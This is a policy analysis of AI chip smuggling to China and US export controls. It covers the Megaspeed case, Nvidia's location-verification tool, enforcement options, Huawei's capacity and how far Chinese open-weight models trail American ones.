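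Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, did not say which chips the requirement covers and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. The software's signed proof of identity works only on Blackwell chips and the next generation, Vera Rubin, so it does not work on the H200. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. A smuggler can also avoid the requirement by posing as another kind of business, such as a manufacturer buying servers for its own use. A legal requirement on every exported chip would cover those buyers, and would also apply to Nvidia's competitors.

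### Surveillance and lost customers

Beijing complained about tracking in Nvidia's chips before the company had announced any. In summer 2025 China's internet regulator said it had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20. It said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The regulator offered no public proof. It had another reason to raise doubts about American chips, since Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese ones.

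The complaint is partly justified, because a chip that regularly contacts a server in another country reveals when it is on and roughly where it is. That is far less intrusive than reading its owner's data, but a foreign customer may wonder what the US government will ask for next. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans stricter legislation in 2027 to require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, which the chip would have to verify before it could connect. Depending on how it worked, such a system could let the US government decide whether a chip in someone else's data centre may run. The objection about kill switches would be much stronger against that bill than against the present one.

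Congress could avoid part of the problem by exempting chips that the US government has licensed for sale in China. Everyone already knows which country those are in, and a method accurate to 20 miles can't show whether the approved buyer still has them. The US would lose little information by exempting them, and Beijing would have one fewer argument against buying them.

Other buyers may care more about delay than surveillance. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a base in Malaysia, told the trade magazine CRN that the November export rule had added a new layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks. Its head of global sales worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence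 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). One reseller doesn't represent the whole market, but his answer suggests that some buyers would accept tracking in exchange for faster licences. The software is free, so trying it would cost them little.

Castro, who favours targeted enforcement, counts the Chip Security Act among the bills that go further than the Remote Access Security Act. But it would not ban sales, and it is probably the closest of the bills before Congress to what he wants, because good location data would help investigators focus on buyers who break the rules. Companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments support the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). These companies know the technology well, but they may be hoping to sell it.

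### Inspectors, informants and stricter checks on buyers

**More inspectors.** BIS could hire more officers without waiting for any technology. If an officer abroad cost $1 million a year, 20 more would cost $20 million, less than half of 1% of what Megaspeed spent. If the host government agreed, they could visit large buyers soon after delivery and come back unannounced. Officers who switched on a sample of the machines and read the identity stored in each chip would be much harder to fool with dummies than officers who only counted servers.

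Warehouse workers, drivers and accountants may know about a diversion long before BIS does. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports of export violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission already runs a similar programme for reports of financial fraud.

The rewards could be large, because BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. In a case like the $170 million plot from March 2026, the maximum fine would be about $340 million and the reward between $34 million and $102 million. That might tempt even a well-paid conspirator to talk. But the informant gets nothing if the government can't collect the fine, and a shell company may have no money left. A programme aimed at smuggling through Asia might therefore need a guaranteed minimum payment.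 BIS would also need staff to sort good tips from malicious ones, some of them from competitors.

**Sellers could check new customers more strictly.** A seller could refuse to deliver more than, say, 1,000 chips to a new buyer until the buyer proves who owns it, how it will pay and where it will run the chips. Electricity supply is a useful test, because a buyer that hasn't contracted for enough power can't use the chips yet. A modern AI chip needs roughly 1 to 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 10,000 chips need 10 to 20 megawatts. This check would have raised doubts about OBON, the Bangkok firm in the Super Micro case, before anyone had to inspect a warehouse.

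Such checks cost little, but they would slow down some honest start-ups, which often order chips before their buildings are finished. They also depend on sellers being willing to turn down money. BIS can now ask the same questions when it considers licences for the five countries on its list, so the remaining gap is mostly in other countries.

### What might have caught Megaspeed

Nobody has established that Megaspeed sent chips to China, so the useful comparison is what each measure would have done in either case.

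| Measure | If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia | If some went to China |
|---|---|---|
| More inspectors | Could have confirmed it sooner | Could have found chips missing, if they checked identities and came back |
| Location verification | Would have confirmed it for chips that were switched on | Would probably have shown chips going silent or answering too slowly |
| Rewards for informants | Little to report | Could have produced documents or witnesses, if someone came forward |
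| Stricter checks on new customers | Might have blocked or delayed lawful business | Might have prevented the sales |

Checks on new customers would have worked earliest. A seller could have found out without an inspector or a tracking system that Megaspeed had little cash and no customers in late 2023. A cautious seller would have delivered a small first batch and waited to see it running before sending more. That would also have delayed Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba, which may have been lawful.

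More inspectors alone might have changed less. Commerce officials were already suspicious in 2024 and saw the boxed equipment in Malaysia that year, yet Megaspeed kept buying. Extra officers could have returned a month later to check whether the boxes were still there, but a senior official would still have had to act on what they found. The department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026.

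Informants might have helped, since two people who know Alice Huang told The Information about very large shipments to China. A reward might have led them or others to go to investigators first, with records. But the two may have had only hearsay.

Location verification would have been most useful for the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not at first account for. Most of them seem to have been Blackwells, whose identity can be verified. If Megaspeed had been required to connect each chip within 90 days of delivery, Nvidia could have given BIS the serial numbers of those that had not connected, and officers could have gone to the warehouses and asked to see them.

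## Whether export controls hold China back or speed up its chip industry

Even if licences, inspections and tracking stopped most smuggling and most large rentals, the benefit to the United States would depend on how soon Chinese companies could replace the lost chips with Chinese ones.

Supporters of export controls say the controls deny China computing power it can't replace. Critics, including Castro, Mueller and Jensen Huang, say the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and that the extra customers and money help them improve faster.

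Export controls can hold China back and also speed up its chip industry. They might take Nvidia chips away from Chinese AI companies in 2027 and lead Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to have bigger factories in 2030. The controls hold China back for as long as the computing power they take away exceeds the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce beyond what they would have made without the controls.

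Before the November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies' computing power in overseas data centres would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*). If the rule stopped all that growth, Chinese chipmakers would have to supply roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, on top of what they already planned, to replace it.

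Huawei's new Ascend 950DT has a processing score of about 8,000 according to the company's announced figures, half that of an H100, so filling the gap would take about 3.6 million 950DTs. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make at most 1.6 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) in 2026. The real gap should be smaller because BIS will probably license some rentals, but Chinese factories are still very unlikely to fill it within a year.

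### What Beijing would do anyway

The critics' claim is weaker if Beijing would build up its own chip industry whatever Washington did. China's $47 billion state chip fund of 2024 came after the American controls, but its first such fund came well before them.

Beijing's instructions to buyers are stronger evidence because they followed American decisions to allow sales. By September 2025, a month after Washington agreed to license the H20, Chinese authorities were telling technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. Their reported order to state-funded data centres followed in November 2025. In January 2026, a month after Trump allowed sales of the H200, they discouraged companies from buying that chip too, as Castro notes. In November 2026 they were reportedly still holding back the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

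Beijing tightened its own limits after Washington loosened its limits. A government that wanted domestic chips only because it couldn't get foreign ones would have loosened them too. This fits Derek Scissors's view that Beijing had already decided to rely less on other countries.

Critics can answer that the damage was done in 2022, when China learned that Washington could cut off its supply. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore whom Kok and colleagues interviewed, thinks the affair also taught China that it can't depend on the goodwill of American corporate leaders. This is a reasonable argument against having imposed the controls but a weaker one for lifting them now, because if China has stopped trusting American suppliers, it will keep building its own industry whether or not the controls are lifted.

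Chinese AI companies still want Nvidia's chips, which Castro attributes to the difference between Beijing's long-term industrial plans and the companies' immediate commercial interests. A company that switches to slower chips falls behind its Chinese rivals right away, while the benefit of a stronger Chinese chip industry comes years later and is shared with those rivals. No company has much reason to switch first, so Beijing has to push them to do it.

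Renting computing power abroad eased this conflict. Chinese companies could train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia while Beijing's import limits kept customers in China for Huawei. The November rule threatens that arrangement. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

The companies reacted quickly, according to Kok and colleagues. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, which owns TikTok. These warnings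 are good evidence that Chinese companies can't easily replace the chips they rent. Executives sometimes blame governments for cuts they would have made anyway, but they have little reason to invent a shortage that makes their products look late.

### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

China's chipmakers are short of factory space and memory rather than customers, which limits how much a protected market can help them. SMIC, the country's top contract chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank whom Kok and colleagues quote. When factories are full, new customers at first raise prices and lengthen queues but add hardly any chips.

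In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Its rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Higher prices could pay for new factories, as the critics expect. But prices rose mainly because high-bandwidth memory became much more expensive, so much of the extra money probably goes to memory suppliers.

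High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor so that the processor can read them faster. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), China's two big memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, are having a record year, but no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with high-bandwidth memory under its own name and has not said who makes the memory. China's shortage of this memory may ease if the supplier is Chinese and can expand, but it could get worse if Huawei is drawing on a foreign stockpile.

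The United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024. It also restricts exports of many of the machines used to make advanced chips. A ban on finished Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, while limits on memory and machines make it harder for Huawei to serve them. The critics' argument is therefore strong against a policy that restricts only finished chips but much weaker against the present combination, at least until Chinese suppliers can make the missing parts.

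Huawei's 950DT has an announced memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, against 4.8 for Nvidia's H200, so it should be fairly good at running models. But it does only about half as much arithmetic. Even if the two chips cost the same in China, a company training a model would pay Huawei about twice as much as Nvidia for the same amount of computing.

Software is where the controls are most likely to help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers have written their code for Nvidia's chips, and rewriting it takes skilled engineers a long time. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), and it now has more help from developers. Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes several changes:

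- DeepSeek has released code for running its models on Ascend chips in commercial use.
- MiniMax took Ascend chips and those of T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, into account when it designed its M4 model.
- Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to Reuters.

This work doesn't depend on SMIC's capacity, and other companies can build on it. It would still be useful to Huawei if Washington lifted every control. However, DeepSeek's code is for running finished models. Training a large model is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without errors.

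Forecasts of market share are weak evidence that export controls have sped up China's chip industry. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported similar expectations for AI servers. But if Beijing keeps Nvidia out, the Chinese share will approach 100% even if Chinese factories don't increase their output. Critics of the controls need evidence that total output has grown faster than it would have without them.

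### How far Chinese models trail American ones

A December commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that the controls had "barely slowed China down" and that Washington should abandon them. The quality of Chinese models seems to support this. Developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test them. Researchers often compare these "open-weight" models with the best closed models, which are mostly American and available only through the developer's service.

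Open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the shortest lag.

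| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests are probably the best guide to how models handle unfamiliar problems, because developers can't train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The trend is less clear. In one of these analyses, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1. In the other, it was widest in December 2024, with DeepSeek's V3. The analyses used different tests and compared different models, so a change of a month or two in either direction means little.

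A lag of this size shows that the controls have not kept Chinese developers years behind. The controls may still have had an effect, since without them the lag might have been shorter or Chinese developers might have taken the lead. The lag also provides little evidence about Chinese chips, because Chinese companies trained many of these models on Nvidia hardware that they had bought, rented or obtained through smugglers. A good model trained on Blackwells in Malaysia shows that the controls have gaps, but not whether Huawei's chips could have replaced the Blackwells.

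Chinese developers can also save computing power by learning from published research and from American models' answers. That would keep the lag short even if the controls were causing a severe chip shortage. And the tests measure how well a single copy of a model performs. A country with few chips may have a model almost as good as the American ones but be unable to serve as many customers or run as many copies to do research automatically.

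The gap in ability can also grow even if the lag in months doesn't. If American models improve twice as fast as before, a model four months behind is missing as much progress as a model eight months behind was at the old pace. All these estimates predate the November rule. Any effect of the rule on training would show up mostly in models that Chinese companies release from 2027 onwards.

### What Nvidia has lost

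When Washington began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia warned that it might have to write off $5.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy* reports that the eventual charge was $4.5 billion for chips and components Nvidia could no longer use, excluding lost sales. Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next.

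Huang usually describes the loss in terms of market share. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to advance. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had by then fallen to 50%, from 95% when President Joe Biden took office. Huang later said it had dropped to zero and that the policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. Wang puts Nvidia's share for the whole of 2025 at 55%. Both figures can be right if Huang meant new sales at the time he spoke, since Nvidia had sold many H20s before the April ban.

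*Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang warns of a ‘tremendous loss’* (Lim, 2025) reports Huang's figure of $50 billion for China's AI market. American companies could lose at most that much in sales there, and only if they would otherwise have sold China every chip it bought.

Washington caused the loss in spring 2025, but Beijing has caused much of it since. Nvidia has confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China even though it had some American licences. At $30,000 each, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion.

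New American restrictions threaten Nvidia's sales to overseas data centres more than its direct sales to China. Chinese companies were expected to add 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. That is about 800,000 B200s, worth around $27 billion at the average price of Megaspeed's imports. Nvidia would lose all of that only if BIS refused every licence and no other customer took the chips. At least two of Nvidia's server partners have already suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. But if American companies are still waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell them many of those that Malaysia doesn't get.

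### Whether China is the biggest casualty

AEI called China the scandal's biggest casualty and wondered whether Huang would still support the country's AI ambitions after his return. So far, he has not fully resumed that support. At the Senate hearing, he conceded that there was "basically no difference" between a Chinese company using chips in Singapore remotely and having them itself, according to Huxiu's account in Chinese. Nvidia has also moved towards supporting legislation on remote access. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that Chinese investors welcomed his reinstatement. Beijing was warier. The state-run Global Times urged the country to "remain vigilant" over chips and trade, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026).

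The November rule has hurt Chinese companies more than the loss of a lobbyist has. BIS was already studying Chinese rentals in August, so it is unclear how much of that damage the scandal caused, but it probably made the rule stricter and led BIS to issue it sooner.

Castro and Mueller expect tighter restrictions to help China instead. Part of their disagreement with AEI comes from treating China as if it had a single interest. Chinese AI companies lose computing power under the restrictions. Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they may have to rent it from Tencent, Alibaba and other rivals that own data centres in China. Chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, however, gain customers, though they can't yet serve them all.

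AEI's claim holds up well for Chinese AI companies over the next year or two. The $1.8 trillion fall in Nvidia's value was much larger than any loss those companies have reported, but it had several causes and investors recovered part of it within weeks. A shortage of computing power would last longer. Castro and Mueller could still be right about the 2030s, if the new customers lead Chinese chipmakers to build factories that Beijing's subsidies alone would not have funded.

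### What would tell the claims apart

Beijing's decision on whether to let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong may provide the earliest evidence. Existing overseas services for Chinese companies will need licences after 17 February 2027, and the chips would replace a large part of what those companies rent. If Beijing lets them in, it will be admitting that Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap yet. If it keeps them out while Tencent and Alibaba cut back, it will show that it puts its chip industry ahead of its AI companies, and that American offers to sell would not keep China dependent. *How Jensen Huang's return as NVIDIA's CEO is going over in China* (Pak, 2026) describes Beijing as still weighing whether it wants Nvidia's chips at all.

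Neither decision would show whether the controls speed up Chinese production. To find out, researchers would need to compare the total computing power of the AI chips China makes in 2028 with what its chipmakers had planned before November 2026. If output exceeds those plans by more than the computing power lost abroad, the critics will have a strong case. If prices stay high, buyers still wait a year, and output only meets those plans, the controls will have held China back.

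Higher output might also come from state subsidies or a breakthrough in memory unrelated to American policy. Knowing who paid for the new factories would help identify the cause. Large advance payments from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, made after they lost access to foreign chips, would suggest that the controls caused the increase, while money from the state chip fund would suggest that it came from a plan Beijing has followed since 2014.
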